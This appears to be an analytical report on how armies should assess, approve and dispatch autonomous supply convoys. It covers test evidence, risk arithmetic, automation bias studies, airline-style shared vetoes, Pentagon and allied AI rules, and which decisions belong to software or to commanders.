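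They also found cases in which a record without failures justified less confidence than a record with a few, because a long clean record can mean that the vehicle never left easy conditions. An army that cancels every trial run in bad weather will get such a record. A few isolated failures, each followed by a recovery to normal driving, are evidence that one failure doesn't bring on the next.

### Carrying evidence from one season to another

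An army with a hundred good runs from one season may want to use them as evidence for the next. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much such evidence could count for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a few stated beliefs and finds the lowest confidence given by any probability distribution that fits them.

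In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in either season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 89.9%. Those winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 summer ones would, and further winter driving adds less and less.

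That is a steep discount for a move from harder conditions to easier ones. Armies more often move from easier conditions to harder ones, with plenty of dry summer trials behind them and a winter road ahead. Nobody could be 90% confident that the winter road is no worse, so the summer runs should count for even less. The method also assumes that the vehicle stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for later work.

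Machine-learning software is another reason for caution. Engineers can often test a bridge at a few loads and calculate how it will behave at the loads in between, but USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, notes that small changes in input can change a learned system's behaviour chaotically. Without a theory of such systems, testers can't safely extend results beyond the conditions they tried. If a convoy succeeds at 100 m and 50 m visibility, that is some evidence about how it will do at 75 m, but very little about 20 m.

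A transport unit can gather evidence at low risk by starting with short, unimportant runs and lengthening them as successes accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a formal version called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of safe driving supports a prediction about a limited number of future runs. The unit could start by carrying water along a 3 km track behind its own lines. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 10%, it would need 29 runs without a failure before moving on to longer ones, and it would have to restart the count when the thaw changes the ground.

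### What a winter trial can add

The US Army plans to test cargo robots in winter at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, in an event called NORTH 27-1 (Northern Operational Resilience and Technology Hardening). UA.News' *US Army to test cargo-delivery robots in winter conditions*, which relays a Defense News report, gives a preliminary date of March 2027. The Defense Innovation OnRamp Hub in Minnesota will run the tests for the 11th Airborne Division, which specialises in Arctic operations.

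Robots entered in the trial will carry supplies from a supply point to soldiers in the field and cross typical winter terrain loaded with cargo. They may be tracked or wheeled, and autonomous or remotely operated. Evaluators will judge payload, ease of loading, performance on steep slopes and obstacles, level of autonomy and technical maturity. UA.News does not list the share of runs that arrive among the criteria, but an officer would need that figure for the formula. Even if a robot completed 20 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

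The Army cautions that Camp Ripley will provide relevant data but cannot replace tests in the Arctic. In Twin Cities Business' *First Take*, Matt Hickey, who heads the Minnesota hub, is more enthusiastic about the state's value for cold-weather preparation, but his job is to bring such work there. March in central Minnesota often brings thaws by day and frost by night, so the event could be a good test of crusted snow and softening ground but is less likely to test deep cold. The Washington Times (2026) reports that near Fairbanks, Alaska, most things start to fail at 20 degrees below zero Fahrenheit (−29°C). Cold like that can disable the supply trucks, the recovery vehicle and the radios on the same night.

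A winter storm also cut 24 hours from a ten-day exercise in Alaska in early 2026 (Moerbe, 2026, *JPMRC 26-02 Coming of Age of the Arctic Combat Training Center*). Stopping is usually sensible in training, where a delivery has little value and W is high by comparison. But if organisers always stop when a storm arrives, the trials leave out the conditions in which a wartime commander will most need an estimate.

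Trial results can go out of date quickly. In November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tested supply robots from six companies, and some of the machines lacked mobility or were too top-heavy to stay stable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. An Army official noted that a robot that struggles in Hawaiian jungle might still be useful in Europe. The companies then got about 45 days to improve their systems before the next assessment. The improved robots will probably do better, but the Army can't simply combine their results with the earlier ones, because the machines will have changed.

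Trials are the best place to lose a truck because there is no enemy, the organisers can keep bystanders away, and a recovery crew can wait for daylight. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to autonomous systems, because a failure may be expensive but poses a different risk to life than one in a crewed vehicle. If an army refuses to risk stranding a truck in a Minnesota field, it will have to learn during real supply runs where its trucks get stuck, and the consequences will be worse.

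### Approving a truck and approving a run

Before any unit receives such a truck, engineers have to judge whether the design is safe enough. The US military does this under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, version E of which dates from 2012. Engineers follow much the same steps as an Army leader planning a mission, and an official has to accept the remaining risk before the system exposes people or equipment to it.

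Under the standard, the first choice is to eliminate a hazard through design. If that isn't possible, engineers reduce it by changing the design, then by adding safety devices, then by adding warnings, and they rely on procedures and training only as a last resort. For a flooded ford, a sensor that stops the truck is therefore better than an alarm, and an alarm is better than a line in the operator's handbook. Design measures and safety devices matter more when the truck has no driver, because nobody is in the cab to heed an alarm.

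Version E also rates software by how much control it has. If software can cause a death and nothing can intervene in time, developers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety functions in depth. This is hard to do for learned software, because its behaviour comes largely from training data and can't be worked out from the code.

Its severity scale rates a death, or a loss of $10 million or more, as catastrophic. Wrecking a $500,000 truck without hurting anyone is only "marginal", the third most severe of four levels. In the Army's risk matrix for missions, losing major equipment or failing the mission can be catastrophic. Both ratings can be correct, because the engineers are rating the damage to the truck, while the officer is rating the failure to deliver its load.

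A change issued on September 27, 2023 added civilian harm to the standard. Hales (2023) quotes the new definition in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. It covers civilian deaths and injuries as well as damage to civilian objects from military operations. Engineers therefore now have to consider the people a driverless truck might meet on the road, although the change gives no value for B. By 2024, a working group had identified 62 gaps in version E and was considering a version F, according to slides published by NDIA.

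The person who approves a design considers the whole fleet over many years. Under version E's usual rules, a program manager can accept low and medium risks, a more senior program executive accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. Suppose a design fault overturns a truck once in 2,000 runs. If 60 trucks each make 100 runs a year, the program manager can expect three overturned trucks annually, which may well justify a redesign. For an officer sending one truck on one run, the same fault has a 0.05% chance of overturning it, far smaller than the chance of bogging down.

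The opposite can be true at a ford. Floods may be so rare over the fleet's life that they barely affect the design rating, but the officer knows the creek has risen a metre since midnight.

An officer who accepts the risk of one dangerous run has not approved the design. A 1% chance of killing someone might be justified once, to keep a position from falling. The same risk on each of 200 runs a year would mean two expected deaths, which the officer was never asked to accept. DoD (2024), a Pentagon manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, covers a step between accepting a run and approving a design, which is checking whether the equipment works for the soldiers who will use it.

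### Are empty trucks expendable?

Makers of unmanned vehicles argue that commanders can accept more risk with them. In Military Times' *Paratroopers test autonomous vehicle with AI for mortar resupply* (2025), Byron Boots of Overland AI calls the company's vehicle "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, and says it costs less than a tenth as much as a traditional crewed combat vehicle. He says the change is moral as well as financial, because commanders need not put soldiers at unnecessary risk. Boots sells the vehicles, but the drop from 84% to 17% in the first table supports his argument.

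The need for recovery crews weakens the case for unmanned trucks less than one might expect. Suppose ten soldiers would spend two hours driving the five trucks, or 20 person-hours per run. Suppose also that a recovery takes eight people four hours, or 32 person-hours, and that 5% of crewed runs need one. A crewed run then exposes people for an average of 20 + 0.05 × 32 = 21.6 person-hours. Unmanned trucks would expose people for longer only if more than 67.5% of their runs needed a recovery.

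But an hour working beside a stranded truck is probably more dangerous than an hour on the move, because the crew stays in one place and the enemy may already know where it is. If that hour is three times as dangerous, the break-even failure rate drops to 26%. Unmanned trucks that fail more often than that on a muddy road would endanger more soldiers than crewed trucks would.

A commander can avoid this by deciding before departure to abandon any truck that gets stuck. That sets R to zero, which lowers the required chance from 17% to 9%. The decision has to be realistic, though, because if the stranded truck blocks the only road to the front, someone will have to go out and move it.

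Scarcity is a stronger objection to treating trucks as expendable. If the army can't quickly replace a lost truck, it also loses the deliveries that truck would have made, so L is higher than the purchase price. If those deliveries are worth another 10, L rises from 1 to 11 and the required chance from 17% to 55%. Ukraine contracts for thousands of robots, while the Hawaii competition may lead the US Army to buy prototypes from one to three companies. A unit with so few trucks might lose them all in a single bad week, so it could also give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as route-planning software does with conditional value at risk.

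At a 17% chance of arrival, five convoys fail on average for every one that gets through. The first illustration counts each failure as a loss of 2 and each delivery as a gain of 10, so the officer breaks even by this measure. But the forward unit goes without supplies five times out of six, which is acceptable only if nothing else would have reached it.

Often something else would have. U.S. Army's *Let's Make Innovative Ideas* recommends crewed trucks in fairly secure rear areas, ground robots where the danger is high, and aerial drones in emergencies or where the sky is safe. The officer has to count the best of these options in W. If soldiers could drive the load with a 95% chance of arriving, that option is worth

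0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 52 = 6.9

even after counting the crew loss of 50. The unmanned run would then need a 74% chance of arrival to be the better choice. If the soldiers' chance were 90%, it would need only 48%. A low bar for unmanned trucks therefore makes sense when the crewed run is very dangerous, but not just because the cabs are empty.

These comparisons depend on the value assigned to the crew loss, and nobody can say what that value should be. If it is 5, the soldiers in the first table would need a 41% chance of arrival, and if it is 500, they would need 98%. A compensation payment such as Ukraine's measures what a death costs the government's budget, not what a life is worth.

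An officer can at least check whether past decisions were consistent. If L and R total 2 and V is 10, refusing a crewed run at 80% but accepting it at 90% implies that the officer values the loss of the crew at between 38 and 88. An officer who then sends soldiers on a similar mission at 60% either values them much less or has misjudged the odds, and a superior could reasonably ask which.

Planners can also avoid putting a price on lives by leaving out the trucks and comparing expected casualties in the forward unit and the recovery crew. Suppose the forward unit would suffer an average of 0.5 casualties in a morning without ammunition, and the recovery crew would suffer 0.1 for each failed run. Sending the convoy then reduces expected casualties only if its chance of arriving is above 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 17%. If the recovery road is under fire and the crew would also suffer 0.5, the threshold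 rises to 50%. If the forward unit can last until noon without losing anyone, leaving at seven prevents no casualties, so even a small risk to the recovery crew is a reason to wait.

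## Which decisions belong to the software, and which to the commander?

The departure rule needs two kinds of knowledge. Software can estimate the chance of arrival from sensor readings and the logs of earlier runs. An officer usually learns how badly the forward unit needs the load, and what else could reach it, by talking to people. Somebody has to combine the two, and an army needs to settle beforehand who makes the final decision.

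### Four arrangements on the foggy road

| Arrangement | What starts the run | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The commander's order | The commander |
| Refusal with override | The commander's order | The software, unless a commander overrides it |
| Approved limits | The software, once conditions meet limits a commander approved earlier | The limits, or a commander's hold |
| Software alone | The software | The software |

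Suppose the trucks' operating limits require 50 m of visibility. At seven, the officer with the five ammunition trucks has only 40 m, and the software estimates a 70% chance that they will arrive.

If the software only advises, the officer reads the warning, calls the forward unit and learns that it will run out of ammunition at about ten. Sending the trucks now looks better than waiting until noon. Because the run is outside the limits, the officer ought to ask somebody more senior first, but nothing in the trucks prevents the officer from sending them without asking.

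Under refusal and override, the software won't let the trucks leave in driverless mode until someone with enough authority enters a name and a reason. This takes a few minutes and forces a second look at the decision. But if the senior officer is asleep or the radio is down, the refusal becomes final, though nobody intended that.

The commander can approve limits the evening before and let the software decide when the trucks leave. For example, they may leave whenever visibility is at least 50 m and the latest wheel-slip reading is acceptable. If it is too foggy at 7.00, they wait, then leave without a phone call when visibility reaches 55 m at 7.40. This works well for a daily water run. But if families start walking down the road at 7.30, the commander will have approved the trip without knowing about them. The commander therefore needs a way to hold the trucks, and someone has to watch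 for reasons to do so.

If the software alone decides whether to send a convoy, it also has to judge how urgently the supplies are needed, probably from stock reports. Suppose the reports show two hours of ammunition left, so the software sends the trucks into fog with 40 m visibility. If a clerk forgot to enter a delivery that arrived overnight, the trucks are running a serious risk for nothing, and it would be hard to say afterwards whose decision that was.

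### What each side knows

The best case for letting the software decide starts with its constant monitoring. It reads the sensors many times a second and applies the same limit at the end of a long night as at the start. It also has no incentive to rate a flood "unlikely" just to avoid a call to headquarters. Finally, it saves officers time. If a district sends 40 convoys a day and each needs 15 minutes of an officer's thought, that adds up to ten hours of work a day even if nothing goes wrong.

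Consistency has a cost, though, because one wrong limit affects every truck, as with Waymo's flood recall.

The best argument for letting the commander decide is that the commander may have information the software lacks, such as a report that the enemy is shelling the crossroads or that a helicopter is free after all. The commander can also change the plan instead of just approving or rejecting it, for example by sending two trucks with a soldier in front. And a superior can question, retrain or punish the commander, which makes the commander think harder about civilians on the road.

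Making an officer responsible is useful only if the officer has the time, information and power to decide differently. Otherwise the officer is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

So much depends on whether a person who looks at the software's advice improves on it. Suppose the software is right with probability a. The person catches a share c of its mistakes, but also rejects a share f of its correct advice. With only two choices, the person helps when

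(1 − a)·c > a·f

Suppose an officer corrects 50% of the software's wrong decisions but also overturns 10% of its right ones. If the software is right 66% of the time, the officer raises the accuracy to about 76%. If it is right 98% of the time, the same officer lowers it to about 89%. An officer who second-guesses good software using the same lidar readings will usually make the decisions worse, but one who knows something the software doesn't, such as the fact that there is a helicopter, may not.

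### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a study for the US Army's research laboratory, is the experiment closest to a real dispatch decision. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. A program called RoboLeader suggested detours, which they accepted or rejected while watching camera feeds for threats and handling messages from command. Some participants received only the suggestion, others also received a reason, and others received still more detail.

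In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that suggestions from the software agent RoboLeader were right 66% of the time, so anyone who accepted them all was wrong about a third of the time. Giving a reason for each suggestion improved performance and reduced automation bias, but adding more detail made both worse again. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, judged from eye movements and responses that people without explanations were likely complacent, while those with the fullest explanations were more likely overwhelmed.

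In a second experiment, participants also got information about the suggested detour. Explanations then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright (2016) suggests in a doctoral dissertation that knowing more about the surroundings can offset some of the harm done by a confusing explanation. All these publications seem to draw on the same two experiments, so they don't independently confirm the findings. The participants also weren't convoy commanders, and no unit was actually short of ammunition.

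People can rely heavily on a computer aid, even when it is wrong. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students without it. When it gave a false prompt, about two-thirds of the responses followed it, although other instruments showed that it was wrong. These were students rather than pilots or commanders, but trained soldiers have made similar mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the crews had been trained to trust the software.

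Adding explanations doesn't reliably fix this. In the experiment behind *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), a robot searched buildings for gunmen and advised participants whether to put on heavy armour. It gave only its finding and advice on one mission, added a bar showing the level of danger on another, and also showed seven thermal images on a third. The results favoured changing the amount of detail to suit a person's trust and workload. That may work for a single operator, but the display would then change whenever one officer took over from another.

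*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a test of whether viewers would accept incorrect information from a drone. The viewers, who were online workers and seven people with drone experience, watched videos and had nothing at stake, so the test is more useful for designing a screen than for predicting what a captain would do.

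Driving studies are more relevant to what happens after departure. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control of an automated car when they weren't under time pressure. At 30 km/h, a truck covers 16 m in the shorter time and 214 m in the longer one. An urgent alarm would speed people up, but emergency braking still can't be left to a remote supervisor.

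In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), a simulated car sounded an alarm before each pedestrian, obstacle or truck, and the driver could take over or let the car continue. The 22 participants generally felt better about a route chosen to suit their level of trust. Their feelings don't show that the route was safer, and an army should be wary of any system supported mainly by evidence that officers like it.

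Handing over control of a real vehicle is harder to study. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five experts played a captain responsible for ten ferries from a control centre on shore. When something went wrong on one vessel, a real research ferry in a harbour, they could take control of it. A study with five participants can show where a handover is confusing, but it is too small to estimate how often handovers would fail.

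### When overriding the software is right

Frequent overrides are sometimes the correct response to limits that are too strict, though an army might treat them as a discipline problem.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 planned runs would fail. The software refuses nine of those ten, but also refuses 18 of the 90 that would have arrived. A refused run therefore still has an 18 in 27, or 67%, chance of arriving. In the earlier illustration, where waiting until noon was a fair option, a run needed a 50% chance of arriving to be worth sending. An officer with an urgent load and empty cabs should therefore, on average, override a refusal, even though the software catches nearly all the runs that would fail.

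In the same illustration, a convoy with soldiers in the cabs requires about 90%, so the officer should accept the refusal. But an officer who has rightly overridden 20 refusals for empty trucks may override another out of habit when soldiers are on board. Reprimanding the officer would help less than having the software account for the load's urgency, so that it refuses less often when the load matters most.

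An override can only change how much risk the army accepts. If the gauge at the ford shows that the current would sweep the truck away, a colonel's approval doesn't make the crossing safer. It therefore makes sense to let officers override a visibility limit, which includes a margin for uncertainty, more easily than a limit based on whether the truck would float.

### How airlines share the decision

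American airlines solved a similar problem by giving two people a veto. Under federal rules for scheduled domestic flights, the captain and a licensed dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. Both must sign the release, and they may sign only if they both believe the flight can be made safely. After take-off, the dispatcher monitors the flight and passes on information that affects its safety. If either thinks the flight can't continue safely as planned, the dispatcher has to cancel it or release it again under a new plan. The captain stays in command of the aircraft and may break the rules as far as an emergency requires.

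A domestic flight that stops at an intermediate airport for more than an hour also needs a new release. The airline has to keep a copy of the release for at least three months.

Two vetoes stop more unwise runs, but also more sound ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 planned runs are unwise, and that each reviewer stops 80% of the unwise runs and 10% of the sound ones. One reviewer lets four unwise runs leave and stops eight sound ones. Two independent reviewers let about one unwise run leave and stop about 15 sound ones. An airline can accept this because a cancelled flight mostly costs money. A unit that is nearly out of ammunition may find seven extra missed deliveries much worse than three extra stranded trucks.

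The benefit of a second veto also depends on the reviewers having independent information. The captain can look out of the window while the dispatcher watches the weather along the whole route. If an officer and a remote driver rely on the same software and forecast, the second veto adds little.

The comparison with airlines fits leader-follower convoys best. The soldier commanding the lead truck is like the captain, who can see the road and shares the danger, and the officer at headquarters is like the dispatcher. In teleoperation, the remote driver can act as captain but isn't in danger. Waypoint navigation has no equivalent of the captain. Software could have a veto, but it has no licence to lose and can't be disciplined, so its refusal is more like an instrument reading below the legal minimum than a captain's decision. The airline practice most worth copying is probably a release that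 expires when conditions may have changed.

### What the rules require

The best-known American policy on military autonomy mostly does not apply to supply trucks. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it expressly excludes unarmed platforms, including autonomous ones. Carrying ammunition as cargo does not seem to make a truck a weapon, since the truck doesn't select or attack targets. Mounting a remotely operated machine gun on it for protection would bring at least the gun under the directive.

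On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the policy directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes people for using terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. "Autonomous convoy" is similarly unclear, since it can mean anything from trucks that follow a soldier to trucks that choose when to leave.

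The memorandum itself applies to supply trucks, because it covers all AI in national security. It requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct what a system does. The software could therefore start a run, but someone must be able to call the trucks back. Contracts must also ensure that no company can disable or materially alter such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Waymo can halt its whole fleet from its own offices, but an army can't leave that power with the firm that makes its autonomy kits.

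The memorandum's statement that commanders are accountable "at every level of command" refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't settle who is responsible if an autonomous truck runs somebody over.

The Pentagon's five AI principles, adopted in February 2020, cover both combat and non-combat uses. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For a convoy, "reliable" means tested within defined uses, which in practice means operating limits, and "governable" means that people can switch the system off when it acts in unintended ways. It is less certain how strictly the Pentagon will apply these principles. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* takes this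 to imply that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

Targeting doctrine is moving toward giving software more initiative. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 under which AI would start actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If armies accept this arrangement for choosing targets, they will find it hard to insist that an officer approve every water run. But that precedent is a weak reason to adopt the arrangement for convoys, given how poorly people monitor in the experiments.

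Britain's defence ministry set out five principles for military AI in 2022, and they apply to trucks as well as weapons. One requires clear human responsibility for a system's outcomes and defined means of human control throughout its life. NATO's six principles, from 2021, include accountability, traceability and the ability to deactivate a system. Neither list specifies who should make the dispatch decision. An army could satisfy both by letting the software refuse a mission and the commander override it, or by letting the software decide within approved limits. Letting the software decide alone would be hard to reconcile with either list.

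### Dividing the work by decision

No single arrangement suits every decision on a run, so it seems better to divide them between the software and the commander according to which has the relevant knowledge and how quickly someone has to act.

| Decision | Who has the last word | What the software may do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | The authority that approves the system; commanders may tighten them | Suggest changes based on its logs |
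| Departure | The commander, in person or by a standing approval for routine loads | Refuse, or leave under a standing approval |
| Speed | The software, below a ceiling set by the commander | Slow down at any time |
| Stopping | Anyone responsible for the convoy, or the software | Go to the nearest suitable stopping place |
| Continuing outside the limits without a link | The commander, before departure | Use a stored permission until it expires |

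An officer in a hurry should be able to accept the risk of a single run outside the limits, if their rank allows it, but not to loosen the limits for everyone.

The commander should decide whether a convoy departs, mainly because that decision depends on how much the supplies are needed and what the alternatives are. A standing approval is reasonable for water or rations on a familiar road, provided it expires and a commander can suspend it. The ammunition run in the fog needs a commander's decision at the time of departure, because the forward unit's situation may change within the hour.

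Speed is the clearest example of a decision that belongs to the software. At 30 km/h a truck travels 500 m in a minute, so it may have passed through the fog bank or left the road by the time an officer approves a lower speed. The commander still sets a maximum speed and can accept a slower trip, but shouldn't be able to remotely order a truck to drive too fast to stop within its sensors' range.

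The power to stop the convoy should be widely shared. A private who notices a child on the road must be able to halt the trucks without first finding a captain. Fewer people should be able to restart them, and only after checking why they stopped.

A lost link is the most awkward case, because nobody can override the software when an override may be needed. The commander therefore has to grant permission in advance, for particular stretches and a limited time. Such a permission might read, "If the link is lost between the bridge and the quarry, continue at no more than 15 km/h in visibility down to 30 m, until 9 a.m." At that speed, with a half-second delay and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the truck needs about 5 m to stop, well within the 30 m of visibility. Outside that stretch, or after 9 a.m., it would return to its normal limits.

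*Foundation models on the bridge* describes a similar approach in shipping. Under the International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships, a vessel that leaves its operating limits would enter a planned fallback and notify its operator. A human could override the fallback at once, and the ship couldn't change its voyage plan without approval. The restriction on changing plans would suit trucks too. The software could steer round a stump on its own, but it should need the commander's approval to take a different valley, because the commander may know who is there.

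### What the officer should see

The officer needs four things before deciding, and they should fit on one screen. For the foggy road, it might look like this:

| Item | At seven o'clock |
|---|---|
| Chance of arrival | 70%, but only 3 earlier runs in visibility below 50 m |
| Main hazard | Soft ground at kilometre 12 |
| Age of the data | Last slip reading five hours old, taken when the road was frozen; the true chance could be as low as 45% |
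| Cost of waiting | 75% chance of arrival at noon; forward unit expects to run out at about ten, reported at 5.40 |

When the software reports the chance of arrival, it should define arrival, since the chance that all five vehicles arrive can be very different from the chance that at least two do. It should also report how many similar runs the estimate is based on, because a poorly calibrated estimate can look as certain as a well-calibrated one. It should name the main hazard so the officer can act on it. If the hazard is soft ground, sending a light vehicle ahead to check kilometre 12 may be worth the 20 minutes, whereas waiting for the fog to lift would help little.

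The age of the data is harder to present. Wright and colleagues found that extra information encouraged complacency when it created ambiguity, and a bare timestamp could easily be ambiguous. A tired officer who sees "Reading five hours old" has to guess how much the age matters. The example therefore translates the age into a lower estimate, which the officer can compare with the 50% that the run requires.

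People should help estimate the risk of waiting. Software can forecast road conditions at noon, but the forward unit has to report how long it can hold out, and the screen should show when it last reported. Without that information, a display full of hazards will make delay look like the safe choice. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone equipment that addresses the same bias by telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use.

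Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a more general scheme for the Army in which a program shows three levels of information: its current plan, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome with its uncertainty. The four items cover most of this in very little space. An officer who has time can press a button to see more, such as the lidar images.

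It might also help if the officer entered a rough judgement before seeing the software's number. An officer who has already written "fifty-fifty" has a reason to ask why the screen shows 90%. This takes a few seconds, but nobody seems to have tested it on convoy commanders.

### What to write down

A useful record lets an investigator reconstruct what the officer knew at seven o'clock without relying on hindsight. It needs to show the screen as the officer saw it, the limits in force, the software version, the decision, who made it and when. It should also include every later stop, override, loss of link and change of speed limit, and what happened to each truck.

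Pentagon rules that took effect on September 8, 2026, require teams that use AI to generate or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must also review and approve changes that AI makes to functions that affect safety. If a truck fails in a way its predecessor didn't, those records would help show whether a software change was responsible.

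The record also makes it easier to assign responsibility fairly. If the trucks left within their limits and the limits were wrong, the authority that approved them is responsible. If the software showed a flooded ford and the officer sent the trucks anyway, the officer is responsible. If the screen showed a dry ford because a sensor had frozen, blaming the officer would be unjust and would leave the sensor unrepaired.

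Officers should have to sign for refusing to send a convoy as well as for an override. Under the counter-drone order that ExecutiveGov describes, anyone who rejects a commander's request has to sign an explanation. If only the officer who sends trucks has to justify the decision in writing, holding them back becomes the easier choice, and the harm to the forward unit won't appear in the convoy's file. One or two sentences should be enough, since people would be tempted to copy the previous day's answer into a long form.

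When the software refuses a run and the officer agrees, even a complete record doesn't show whether the trucks would have made it. Overrides supply some of that evidence, but officers choose runs they think are likely to succeed, so those runs don't represent refused runs in general. In training, an army could send out one in ten refused runs, chosen at random, with empty trucks on a closed road. If most of them arrive, the software's limit is too strict.
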